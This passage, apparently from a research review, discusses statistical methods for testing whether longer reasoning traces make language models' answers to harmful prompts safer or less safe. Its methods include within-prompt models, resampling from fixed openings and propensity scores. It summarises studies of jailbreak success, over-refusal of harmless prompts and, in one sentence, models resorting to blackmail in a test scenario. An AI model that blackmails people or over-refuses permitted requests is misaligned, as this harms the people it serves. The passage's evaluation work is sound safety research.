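logit P(unsafeᵢⱼ) = a + uᵢ + b × (lengthᵢⱼ − mean lengthᵢ) + c × mean lengthᵢ.

The random intercept is uᵢ, b is the within-prompt slope, and c accounts for the association between prompts. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, *Comparing multilevel and fixed effect approaches in the generalized linear model setting* (2024) found that this correction nearly eliminated the bias that the uncorrected model showed in both small and large samples. With small samples, the corrected model was also less biased than ordinary fixed effects, so it is a reasonable alternative to conditional logistic regression.

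Checking how well a model predicts won't reveal the problem. *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* explains that correlation between the predictor and the baseline helps prediction for new clusters, because the predictor then carries information about the cluster. So a plain random-intercept model could predict unsafe answers on new prompts quite well and still give the wrong sign for b.

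### A worked example with four prompts

In this invented example, a researcher draws ten traces for each of four harmful prompts, then labels each prompt's five shortest traces "short" and its five longest "long".

| Prompt | Unsafe after short traces | Unsafe after long traces | Difference (long − short) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 points |
| B | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −40 points |
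| C | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −20 points |
| D | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 points |

B and C are *mixed-outcome prompts*, which yield both safe and unsafe answers. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines their odds ratios without fitting a regression. For each prompt, the researcher multiplies the number of unsafe long traces by the number of safe short ones, which gives 1 × 2 = 2 for B and 3 × 1 = 3 for C. They then multiply the safe long traces by the unsafe short ones, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 for B and 2 × 4 = 8 for C. The combined odds ratio is (2 + 3)/(12 + 8) = 0.25. The full formula also divides each product by the prompt's number of traces, but every prompt here has ten, so this doesn't change the ratio. Both products are zero for A and D, so those prompts don't affect the result. Conditional logistic regression gives 0.28 on the same data, and ordinary fixed-effects regression gives 0.25.

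The average difference is −30 percentage points over B and C, the prompts where the model's decision varied, and −15 over all four prompts in the benchmark. Both figures are correct. The straight-line model gives −15 if the researcher keeps every prompt and −30 if they drop A and D. The gap grows as mixed-outcome prompts become rarer. If only 5% of prompts were mixed, a difference of −30 points among them would be −1.5 across the benchmark.

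Beck found the same kind of gap in a real dataset on whether democracies have better-educated leaders. With all 1,146 observations, a straight-line model estimated that democracy raised the chance that a leader had a graduate degree by 26 percentage points. Without the 190 observations from countries where no leader ever had such a degree, the estimate was 29.5 points, almost identical to the 29.7 from logistic regression. Beck recommends reporting both estimates, and argues that choosing between them requires an assumption that data cannot test about whether the effect in the uniform groups is truly zero.

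Unlike political scientists, who can't rerun a country's history, researchers who study language models can sample prompt A another hundred times. If an unsafe answer turns up, the prompt's answers were never uniform, and it contributed zero to the average only because it had been sampled too few times.

The 40 answers in this example establish little. The odds ratio of 0.25 suggests a large effect, but it is based on only 20 answers to two prompts. If length had no effect, a difference at least this large in favour of the long traces would still occur by chance about 18% of the time.

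### How many samples it takes to see a mixed outcome

If a prompt gets an unsafe answer with probability p each time, the chance that k samples include both outcomes is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Unsafe rate of the prompt | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

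A prompt that produces an unsafe answer 2% of the time will show no failures in most ten-sample studies, and it takes 149 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Such prompts may matter most for well-trained models, since a 2% failure rate means many unsafe answers across millions of conversations.

Seeing one unsafe answer is only a start, because a prompt with a single failure adds very little information about length. With equal numbers of short and long traces and a modest effect, the variance of the estimated log odds ratio is roughly

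4 / (total traces × p(1 − p)).

Suppose long traces halve the odds of an unsafe answer, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 260 traces in total if each prompt's unsafe rate is near 50%, about 410 if it is near 20%, and about 3,300 if it is near 2%. By this formula, 100 prompts with 10 traces each are as informative as 20 prompts with 50 each. Using more prompts is usually better because the effect of length may vary from prompt to prompt. However, having few traces per prompt (small k) requires the conditional model.

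A pilot run can save money by finding the prompts with mixed outcomes, so the researcher can spend most of the budget on them. The result then applies only to such prompts. In Larsen's data, about 89% of the copyright requests fell below the threshold for a stable decision (80% of answers sharing a label), compared with 22% of hacking requests. A within-prompt study of those 876 prompts would get much of its evidence from requests for song lyrics and book passages, and perhaps little from requests about weapons.

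Grading errors are more likely to make a prompt look mixed as k, the number of samples per prompt, grows. Suppose a model always refuses a prompt but the grader wrongly marks 1% of refusals as unsafe. With 50 samples, the prompt has a 39% chance of looking mixed. If the errors are unrelated to trace length, these false cases pull the estimated effect towards zero. Researchers can reduce this bias by having a second grader or a person check the answers with the rarer label on each prompt.

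The published share of prompts with mixed outcomes depends heavily on the scoring rule. With Larsen's three labels, an average of 24.9% of prompts had mixed outcomes. When Larsen reduced the labels to safe and unsafe, the average fell to 17.8% if partial help counted as unsafe and to 11.4% if it counted as safe.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides counts for newer commercial models, though on harmless prompts, where refusing is the error. For each of six models, Jordan took the harmless prompts that the model had refused once and sent each one four more times. The share of these prompts that received both refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting only replies on which two graders agreed. Under the most permissive rule for handling disagreements, the shares ranged from 21.8% to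 34.5%. Jordan treats the figures as rough orders of magnitude. Four samples will also miss many prompts whose outcome varies only occasionally.

### What within-question studies of accuracy have found

Two studies have compared longer and shorter reasoning traces for the same question, and both measured accuracy. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* tested ten reasoning models on 300 competition mathematics questions, 50 from each of six difficulty levels, and on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The researchers measured each trace in characters because models divide text into tokens differently. They subtracted each question's average length and accuracy from the values for its traces, dropped the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, and correlated the remaining differences in length with those in accuracy.

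Among repeated answers to the same question, shorter traces were more often correct for most models on both tests. In mathematics, this association was most consistent at the three hardest levels. At the easier levels the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the association was not significant across GPQA-Diamond as a whole, but it was significant among the test's hard graduate-level questions.

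The evidence is somewhat weaker for nine of the ten models because their 16 traces per question came from four temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.0, and the researchers subtracted one average per question instead of one per temperature. If higher temperatures led to both longer traces and more mistakes, temperature would explain some of the association between length and mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran at a single temperature, so this can't affect its results.

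The researchers also fitted a random-intercept model. Its estimates had the same sign as the correlation wherever the correlation was significant, and they describe this as a second line of evidence. But their model left out each question's mean trace length. Harder questions probably draw longer traces and more wrong answers, so any influence from differences between questions would push the model's estimate in the same direction as the within-question result. The agreement is therefore weaker support than it seems, and the correlation with question averages removed is the better evidence.

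In a further test, the researchers drew 64 traces per question and used the answer from the shortest one. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA-Diamond, this generally beat picking a trace at random, though GPT-OSS-120B was an exception. The result shows that the association between length and accuracy is strong enough to be useful. The researchers call it causal evidence, but choosing the shortest trace doesn't change the length of any trace. The test would succeed just as well if an early accident, such as a wrong turn, caused both the extra length and the wrong answer. The researchers favor the explanation that abandoned lines of reasoning, which lengthen a trace, lead to wrong answers.

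The same rule, picking the shortest trace, reduced Qwen models' accuracy to zero on another set of mathematics questions. The researchers suspect that these questions were in Qwen's training data. Broken output could also explain the result, because the rule will always pick an empty or interrupted trace if there is one. A safety study should check for such traces before comparing lengths.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, drew 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models at temperature 1, using two mathematics benchmarks. They standardised length within each question, so that a value of +1 meant one standard deviation longer than that question's average correct response. This puts questions on a common scale even if a model's traces run to 300 tokens on one and 5,000 on another. They then sorted the questions by how often the model solved them.

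Length mattered mainly for questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On these, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct response and was lower for shorter and longer responses. Accuracy stayed high at nearly all lengths on easy questions and low at all lengths on hard ones. Three models from other families, two Gemma and one DeepSeek, showed broadly similar patterns, though less clearly in some cases. A single slope b could miss this kind of peak, because the fitted line could be flat when very short and very long traces both do worse. Adding a squared length term, or dividing each prompt's traces into three groups by length, would reveal the curve.

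The effect of length could appear concentrated on partly solvable questions because accuracy is measured in percentage points. If longer traces multiplied the odds of success by 0.25 on every question, accuracy would drop from 50% to 20% on a question of middling difficulty but only from 2% to 0.5% on a very hard one. The finding therefore doesn't show that length has no influence on very easy or very hard questions. The same applies to prompts with unsafe rates near 0% or 100%.

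He and colleagues set the scale using only the correct responses, which is partly why those responses fall close to zero. The effect is strongest on questions with only a few correct responses, though He and colleagues excluded questions with fewer than three. A safety study could easily avoid this problem by standardising with all of a prompt's traces, safe and unsafe together.

Their counts show that the method discards much of the data even with 64 samples. Qwen3-8B got every response right or every response wrong on 89% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so on 62% of the questions in the harder MATH500 set.

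They also used the within-question comparison in training. For each question, the training program split 16 sampled responses into a shorter and a longer half and rewarded whichever length had been more accurate. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 57.4% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 54.8% when training rewarded only correct answers, and used 11% fewer tokens. Judging a single question from a few responses was unreliable. Where the 16 responses favoured one length, a random 4 of them favoured the same length only about half the time, and a random 8 about three-quarters of the time. With so few responses per prompt, researchers need to combine many prompts to get a reliable estimate.

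### No equivalent study of safety

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare the unsafe rate after longer and shorter natural traces of the same prompt. The accuracy results are a weak guide to what such a comparison would show. In mathematics, a longer trace on the same question is often a sign that the model has made a mistake and started again. On a harmful request, a trace may instead run long because the model is complying and working out the answer, which would make long traces look dangerous, or because it is examining the request more carefully, which might make them look protective.

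Two safety studies came close to comparing reasoning length across repeated samples of the same prompt. Larsen collected 20 labels per prompt but didn't analyse reasoning length. Ri and colleagues had 32 responses per prompt with thinking switched on, but used them to compare responses with and without thinking.

Another of their results suggests that mixed outcomes may be fairly rare. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, before any visible reasoning. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, it ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. That state depends almost entirely on the prompt, so differences between prompts must explain much of the variation in outcomes. However, the classifier compared responses to different prompts, so this result can't show how often repeated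 samples of one prompt end differently.

Even so, a study of that size would have enough data to detect quite a small difference between long and short traces. If 15% of the 2,500 harmful prompts had mixed outcomes, 32 samples of each would give 12,000 usable traces. With an average p(1 − p) of 0.1 among those prompts, the margin of error on the odds ratio would be about 11% either way.

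## What still differs between two traces of the same prompt

Sampling one prompt repeatedly removes the differences between prompts, but it doesn't make trace lengths random. The model ends each trace at a point that depends on what it has written so far, including any decision to refuse. Two traces of the same prompt can therefore differ in length because they differ in outcome.

In an invented example, a researcher draws 100 traces for one harmful prompt, and the number of tokens has no effect on the answer. In 80 of the traces, the model decides in its first sentence whether to help.

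| First sentence | Length of trace | Traces | Unsafe answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decides to refuse | Under 300 tokens | 50 | 0 |
| Decides to comply | Over 600 tokens | 30 | 30 |
| Undecided | 300 to 600 tokens | 10 | 5 |
| Undecided | Over 600 tokens | 10 | 5 |

Of the 40 traces over 600 tokens, 35 end in unsafe answers (88%), compared with 5 of the 60 shorter ones (8%). A within-prompt comparison would show a gap of 79 percentage points, and prompt fixed effects wouldn't help, since they remove only what is constant about the prompt. The entire gap comes from *reverse causation*, because the decision determines the length and isn't influenced by it.

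### How a decision changes the length

A trace can end early if the model decides to refuse, whereas a model that decides to help often goes on to plan. Some safety training teaches these short refusals directly. R1-ACT, one of the training methods that Ri and colleagues tested, uses example traces containing a statement that the instruction is harmful and that "no further consideration is necessary".

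Nobody appears to have published the lengths of refusing and complying traces for the same prompt, so the evidence that complying traces run longer is indirect. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on Sorry-Bench and labelled each sentence of its traces as safety-related or not. Safety-related sentences made up 36.8% of the tokens in traces that ended in refusal and 17.6% in those that ended in compliance. On a set of complex jailbreak prompts, the shares were 24.8% and 6.4%.

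If refusing and complying traces had each contained 100 tokens about safety, the Sorry-Bench shares would imply total lengths of about 270 and 570 tokens, respectively. But Wei and colleagues don't report the two lengths separately, so the complying traces may instead have contained less about safety. The shares also pool different prompts. Lee and colleagues' finding that responses to benign prompts are longer has the same limitation.

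Wei and colleagues interpret their figures as evidence that more safety reasoning makes a model harder to trick, but the figures would look the same if the model had first decided to help and then spent the rest of the trace on the task. They then trained models to reason more about safety, which cut one DeepSeek model's unsafe rate on WildJailbreak from 68.7% to 5.6%. The training also directly rewarded refusals of harmful requests, so we can't tell from this result what the extra reasoning contributed.

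On harmless prompts, the same mechanism would link short traces to over-refusal, though the direction could differ for some models. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, learned to reason about written safety policies in its trace, and a model like that might write more before refusing a borderline request than before answering a simple one.

### Drawing several answers from each trace

Reverse causation matters most if the model's decision forms early, with much of the trace still to come. Researchers can use *nested sampling* to check whether the decision forms in the trace at all. They draw several traces for each prompt and several answers from each finished trace, then compare how much the answers vary between traces of the same prompt with how much they vary within a single trace.

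Yamaguchi and colleagues used 1,946 prompts from five benchmarks and another 500 borderline prompts. They drew 5 traces per prompt and 5 answers per trace. For each prompt, they calculated the standard deviation of all its scores on the 0-to-1 compliance scale and the average standard deviation among answers that shared a trace.

Suppose a prompt has four traces. Two always lead to refusal, one always leads to compliance, and one leads to compliance half the time. Overall, 37.5% of answers comply, so the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.48. The standard deviations within the four traces are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.125, so most of the variation is between traces.

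| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from one trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of the drop comes from the smaller sample, because five answers often agree by chance. If a model complied with a prompt 10% of the time regardless of the trace, the standard deviation would average about 0.28 over 25 answers but less than 0.20 over five. The drop for Qwen3-8B is proportionally similar, so it is weak evidence by itself. The drop for GPT-OSS-20B is far too large to explain this way.

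Individual prompts give clearer evidence. Yamaguchi and colleagues report ten answers from each of five traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced for a request for instruction in identity theft. All ten answers were refusals for three of the traces and fully compliant for the other two. GPT-OSS-20B had a similar split on a question about phrases that might unintentionally trigger feelings of self-harm. On prompts like these, the completed trace almost determines whether the model refuses or complies.

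### When the decision settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues used *prefix resampling* to find out when the outcome becomes fixed. They cut a trace after its first sentence, kept that opening as the prefix, and had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The outcome is fixed once all ten runs from a prefix end the same way.

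They did this for two models, with 32 prompts each. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the outcome usually settled early, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it settled gradually over the trace.

The opening sentence didn't always determine whether the distilled model complied as clearly as it did for the identity theft prompt. For a request to create a hoax website, compliance averaged 0.60 after an opening that only restated the task, with the model refusing in some runs and helping in others.

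Ri and colleagues looked for the same point in a different way. They drew eight traces per prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and had the model answer immediately, eight times from each cut. If a fraction q of those eight answers are refusals, the cut trace scores 4q(1 − q), which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average of these scores is the *continuation variance*. The four traces in the example above have refusal rates of 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, so they score 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a continuation variance of 0.25.

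In all four models that Ri and colleagues tested, continuation variance was below 0.2 after 20% of the trace and fell further at later cuts. Eight coin flips would average 0.875 on this measure. Ri and colleagues conclude that the model mostly continues in the direction it took at the start.

They also examined traces whose text swings between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. These swings appeared in 15% to 34% of traces, depending on the model. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no significant difference to the answer, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of sampled answers already agreed. So a trace can contain many tokens of apparent deliberation after the outcome has settled.

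The first-token classifier has little bearing on differences between traces of the same prompt. Two such traces have barely diverged at the first token, so the classifier would give them nearly the same score even if one later ended in refusal and the other in compliance. Its AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 is the share of refusal-compliance pairs in which it scores the refusal higher. For example, if three refusals score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two compliances score 0.5 and 0.2, the refusal scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

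### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that the answer varies little once the trace is complete. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace influences the decision, while Ri and colleagues describe it as largely a rationalisation after the fact.

Much of this difference could come from the choice of prompts. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, and a prompt that always gets the same outcome adds zero to continuation variance at every cut. If 85% of prompts are like this and the other 15% still have an even chance of either outcome after 20% of the trace, continuation variance would be 0.15 × 0.875 = 0.13. That fits the published result, even though every mixed-outcome prompt is still undecided. The further fall at later cuts suggests that some prompts were still undecided at 20%.

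Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 prompts per model for which different traces led to different outcomes and each complete trace almost determined the answer. A within-prompt comparison gets all its evidence from prompts with mixed outcomes, so these unusual prompts are more relevant to it than typical ones.

The studies also differ in what the model did after the cut: in Yamaguchi and colleagues' test it went on thinking, and in Ri and colleagues' it had to answer at once. A model might refuse every time if stopped at 20% and comply every time if allowed to finish. Continuation variance would be zero at both points and would not reflect the reversal. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, a 2026 study of arithmetic, separately records whether the model can give the right answer at a given point and whether that answer stays right at every later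 point. Complete reversals on safety prompts are probably uncommon, since at least 70% of prompts in Ri and colleagues' tests kept the same majority outcome with thinking switched off.

How much reverse causation is likely therefore depends on the model. On mixed-outcome prompts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B often writes nearly all of its trace after the decision, so the trace's length can hardly have caused the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning has more opportunity to affect the outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain this difference, but the models also differ in size, and neither study reports trace lengths by outcome.

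### Abandoned attempts in mathematics and science

A wrong turn can also make a trace longer and its answer worse, even if the extra tokens are harmless in themselves. The best evidence for this comes from mathematics and science.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, which found that shorter traces of the same question were more often correct, also measured the *failed-step fraction*, the share of a trace's steps that belong to abandoned attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet diagrammed each trace's steps and marked the abandoned ones. Among traces of the same question, a lower fraction went with higher accuracy for all ten models on both tests, a more consistent pattern than the one for length. Choosing the trace with the lowest fraction from a set of 64, rather than a random one, raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5% to 13%.

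The researchers calculated each correlation separately, however, so they didn't test whether length still predicts mistakes among traces with the same failed-step fraction.

They did test the effect of failed attempts by editing traces. They took 80 DeepSeek-R1 traces and 160 GPT-OSS-120B traces that had ended in wrong answers to mathematics questions, and cut each one just after an abandoned branch. They made three versions of each trace, one with the branch kept, one with it deleted, and one with it replaced by a short summary. The model continued eight times from each version. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

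| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. This is better causal evidence than the correlations, but it probably overstates the effect. Every edited trace had failed, so each probably contained something that led to the failure, and going back to any earlier point would remove some of it. Deleting equally long stretches of successful steps would show how much of the gain was due to the failed branches. The evidence on whether length itself lowered accuracy is mixed. Replacing the branch with a summary recovered most of the gain in three cases, but for GPT-OSS-120B's first failed branch,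 a brief mention was almost as harmful as the full text.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the answer GPT-OSS-20B would give after each sentence of its reasoning and found a related pattern. On mathematics problems, traces in which the model was at some point confident of an answer other than its final one averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. These averages mix easy and hard problems, so difficulty accounts for part of the gap.

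On a safety prompt, the equivalent of a failed attempt might be a misreading of the request or an argument for helping that the model later drops. Such text could lengthen the trace and still influence the answer. No study appears to have measured a failed-step fraction for safety decisions.

### Resampling from a fixed opening

Researchers can reduce these biases by comparing traces that share an opening as well as a prompt. They cut a trace at a chosen point, have the model finish it many times, and compare the longer continuations with the shorter ones. In the regression, each opening gets its own baseline, as each prompt did before. Anything that happened before the cut, such as an early decision or mistake, is then the same for every trace in the comparison.

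The comparison excludes openings that always lead to the same outcome. In the invented example, this removes the 80 traces whose first sentence determined whether the answer was safe. Among the remaining traces, half the answers are unsafe whether the trace is short or long, so the gap between short and long traces falls from 79 points to the correct value of zero.

The method can require many runs. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) drew 100 continuations for every sentence in *Thought Branches* when they studied why models resort to blackmail in a test scenario, so a single trace of 50 sentences would require 5,000 runs. In a separate test of hiring decisions, they drew 500 traces for each version of a résumé, continued each trace only once from every sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings. A length comparison could cut traces at fewer points. Using 200 mixed-outcome prompts,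 5 openings from each and 20 continuations per opening would require 20,000 runs.

Reverse causation can still bias the comparison after the cut, because the decision to refuse or comply affects how long the reasoning runs. One continuation can settle on refusal in its first sentence and end there, while another settles on compliance and goes on to planning. A later cut leaves less time for this, but by then fewer openings are still undecided and the continuations vary less in length. Continuations can also still take wrong turns after the cut. Resampling measures how the text in the opening affects the outcome, but the model still determines how long each continuation runs.

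If researchers lengthen a trace by inserting text and the safety of the answer doesn't change, the model may simply have ignored the text. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail tests, sentences that the researchers wrote themselves or copied from other traces had effects close to zero. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced at the same point in the trace had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

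### Counting only the tokens before the decision

Another option is to count only the tokens before the decision. Suppose the model settles on refusal after 150 tokens in one trace and stops at 200, while in another it settles on compliance after 150 and then plans its answer until it reaches 900. The total lengths differ by 700 tokens, but the reasoning before the decision is equally long in both.

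This requires defining when a decision has settled. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses the first position where the eventual answer leads by a sufficient margin and then stays in the lead. For safety, a researcher could cut the trace after each sentence, draw 20 answers from each cut, and find the first cut where at least 95% of answers match the final outcome, both there and at every later cut. The number of tokens up to that cut then replaces total length in the regression.

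A 40-sentence trace with 20 answers per cut needs 800 answers, though they can be short if a sentence or two is enough to identify a refusal. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Theater* that thorough resampling can take too much compute for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Their group and Scalena's each trained small classifiers to read the answer, or how settled it is, from the model's internal state. On mathematics problems, the classifier from Scalena's group detected the settled answer within two sentences in 92% of GPT-OSS-20B's traces and fired too early in 6%. It never detected the settled answer in 25% of a Gemma model's traces. A safety study would need to train a classifier on refusals, and would still need some resampling to label the training data.

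Counting this way removes the bias from short refusals and long planning, but traces that settle late may still differ from those that settle early. In the invented example, 30 of the 80 traces that settle in the first sentence are unsafe (38%), and so are 10 of the 20 that settle later (50%). The gap is about 12 points, even though length still has no effect. The count also still includes failed attempts before the decision.

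The method could also discard some real effects. Scalena and colleagues altered the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics after the point where its answer had apparently settled. When they changed half of them, the final answer changed in 28% of runs. Text after the decision usually matters less than text before it, but it can still affect the answer.

The amount of text to count before an answer settles depends on the model and the task. Gemma's answers typically settled after 13% to 23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B's after 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues found that answers to easy recall questions were often readable near the start, while answers to hard science questions emerged gradually. If a safety decision settles in the first sentence of every trace, the counts will be too similar to compare usefully.

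### Comparing traces that are still running

The easiest correction uses traces the researcher already has. They choose a token count, discard every trace that ended before it, and compare the lengths and outcomes of the rest. Medical researchers use a similar method, landmark analysis, which follows only the patients still alive at a set date so that early deaths can't make a slow treatment look effective.

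A cut-off of 300 tokens removes the 50 quick refusals in the invented example. Of the remaining traces, 5 of the 10 that end by 600 tokens are unsafe (50%), compared with 35 of the 40 that run longer (88%). The gap falls from 79 percentage points to 38. The remaining gap comes from the 30 traces in which the model decided at the start to comply and was still planning its answer at 300 tokens.

Using a cut-off needs no extra runs, but here it discards half the data, and the result applies only to traces that reach the cut-off. A single cut-off also suits some prompts better than others, since 300 tokens may cover only the introduction on one prompt and nearly the whole trace on another. A separate cut-off for each prompt, such as the length that three-quarters of its traces reach, avoids this problem.

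Researchers who can do some resampling could combine this with fixed openings. They would cut every surviving trace at 300 tokens, continue each one 20 times, and keep only the openings that still lead to both outcomes. In the example, this drops the 30 traces in which the model was planning a harmful answer and brings the gap back to zero. With a real model, some continuations would still run long because the model took a new wrong turn, and others would stop early because it had just decided to refuse.

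## Matching prompts on ambiguity, harm category and difficulty

Researchers can't always sample a prompt repeatedly. The logs of a deployed model usually hold one trace per prompt, privacy rules may forbid sending a user's message through the model again, and the developer may have retired the model. Repeated sampling can also be too expensive, since drawing 20 new traces for each of 100,000 logged prompts takes two million runs. A researcher with one trace per prompt has to compare different prompts, chosen to be as alike as possible.

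Matching would pair, for example, a long trace from an ambiguous request about medication, written in Hindi, with a short trace from another request of the same kind. Unlike repeated sampling, matching controls only for the features researchers measured, and only as well as they measured them.

### Choosing features fixed before the trace begins

Every feature used to match prompts should be fixed before the model starts writing its trace. Harm category, language and prompt length qualify, as do ratings of how ambiguous the request is and whether it hides its purpose. Harm category alone is too coarse, since requests within a category, such as requests for advice, can differ a great deal. The five-point scale in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* is one way to rate ambiguity. Raters should see only the prompt, because reading a long, hesitant trace may lead them to rate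 the request as more ambiguous than it is.

Other models' behaviour can also be used to measure difficulty. *OR-Bench* (2024) contains 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, in ten categories, and a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. Membership of the hard subset can serve as a difficulty label, but only for harmless prompts. For harmful ones, the equivalent would be the share of other models that give an unsafe answer. The label is unsuitable for testing a model that helped define it, since that model's own refusals helped select the prompts. Such labels also become outdated. GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 refused 49% of the full set and Claude-2.1 refused 73%, while newer models often refuse far less, so an old model's refusals may be a poor guide to which prompts are hard for a current model.

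Human difficulty ratings have a similar problem, because adjusting for what people find hard may not adjust for what a model finds hard. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed answers to relational reasoning puzzles from people and six reasoning models, with a separate baseline for each puzzle. Correct answers had reasoning traces about 36% longer than wrong ones when the models' answers alone determined the baselines, but about 39% shorter when the models shared baselines with a much larger human sample. Neither figure is firm, since each model made only five to eight mistakes, and both concern accuracy rather than safety.

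### Why features of the trace don't belong

Matching prompts on features of the reasoning trace can remove part of the effect of length, possibly a large part. Hedges, policy citations and mentions of a hidden purpose are examples of such features, and they are tempting to match on because a program can easily count them.

Suppose a set of requests has a hidden harmful purpose. The model detects it in 60% of long reasoning traces and 20% of short ones. Its answers are unsafe 10% of the time when it has detected the purpose and 90% of the time when it hasn't. The unsafe rate is then 42% after long traces and 74% after short ones, a benefit of 32 percentage points. If a researcher matches on whether the model detected the purpose, long and short traces have the same unsafe rate within each group, so the comparison shows no benefit.

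Another drawback is that hedging is related to the outcome even among traces of equal length. On visual puzzles, Wang found 0.43 more hedging phrases per 1,000 characters in traces that led to wrong answers, after controlling for the puzzle, the model and trace length. On the relational puzzles, traces that led to wrong answers were more repetitive. If hedging is similarly related to unsafe answers, matching on hedging would mean matching partly on whether the answer was safe.

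### Pairing prompts and checking the result

In the worked reversal, which has 1,000 clear and 1,000 ambiguous requests, matching pairs a long trace with a short one from the same group. Only 100 clear requests had long traces and only 100 ambiguous ones had short traces, so using each trace at most once gives 100 clear pairs and 100 ambiguous pairs, and discards 1,600 of the 2,000 traces. On average, the unsafe rate in these pairs is 6.5 percentage points lower after long traces than after short ones.

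The researcher could instead match every long trace to a short one, reusing short traces as needed. Nine-tenths of the long traces came from ambiguous requests, so the estimate becomes 36.2% − (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 50%) = −9.3 points. Matching every short trace to a long one gives (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%) − 9.5% = −3.7 points. All three figures are correct, but they have different *estimands*, meaning the exact quantities they estimate. A developer deciding whether to shorten the model's long traces needs the −9.3, and one deciding whether to lengthen its short traces needs the −3.7.

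*Stratification* uses all the traces, as the reweighting in the worked reversal did. The researcher finds the difference between long and short traces within each group of similar prompts, then averages these differences across groups, and can choose the weights.

Before looking at safety, the researcher should check *balance*, meaning whether the long and short groups have similar features. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a tutorial for medical statisticians, suggests plotting each feature or reporting the difference in its mean or percentage, and adds that a sensitivity analysis may be needed if substantial imbalance remains. Many researchers divide the difference in means by the feature's standard deviation and aim for a result below 0.1. In the unmatched counts, 90% of long traces and 10% of short ones come from ambiguous requests, a difference of 2.7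 standard deviations.

Matching also requires *overlap*, meaning that each kind of prompt must have produced both long and short traces. If a model refuses every blunt request for bomb instructions within 200 tokens, the logs contain no evidence about how it would answer after reasoning longer. The researcher has to exclude those prompts and limit the conclusion to the rest. Matching on more features makes such gaps more common. Ten harm categories, five levels of ambiguity, four languages, three bands of prompt length and a yes-or-no label for whether the request is disguised make 1,200 combinations, so 2,000 traces would average fewer than two per combination.

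The usual solution to this problem is the *propensity score*, which Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proposed in 1983. Here it would be the probability of a long trace given the prompt's features, P(long | x), which a researcher can estimate by logistic regression. The researcher can then pair long and short traces with similar scores, even if their prompts differ in individual features. Over many such pairs, the features should balance between the long and short traces.

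### A propensity score for trace length

Sorting traces into long and short treats one of 600 tokens like one of 20,000. Imbens (2000), in *The role of the propensity score in estimating dose-response functions*, extended the score from two treatments to several. Hirano and Imbens (2004), in *The Propensity Score with Continuous Treatments*, then adapted it to a treatment that can take any value in a range, as trace length nearly can. For length t and prompt features x, they define

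r(t, x) = f(t | x),

where f is the probability density of length among prompts with those features. The *generalised propensity score* of an actual trace is R = r(T, X), the density at the length it really had.

Applied to safety, their procedure would have four steps:

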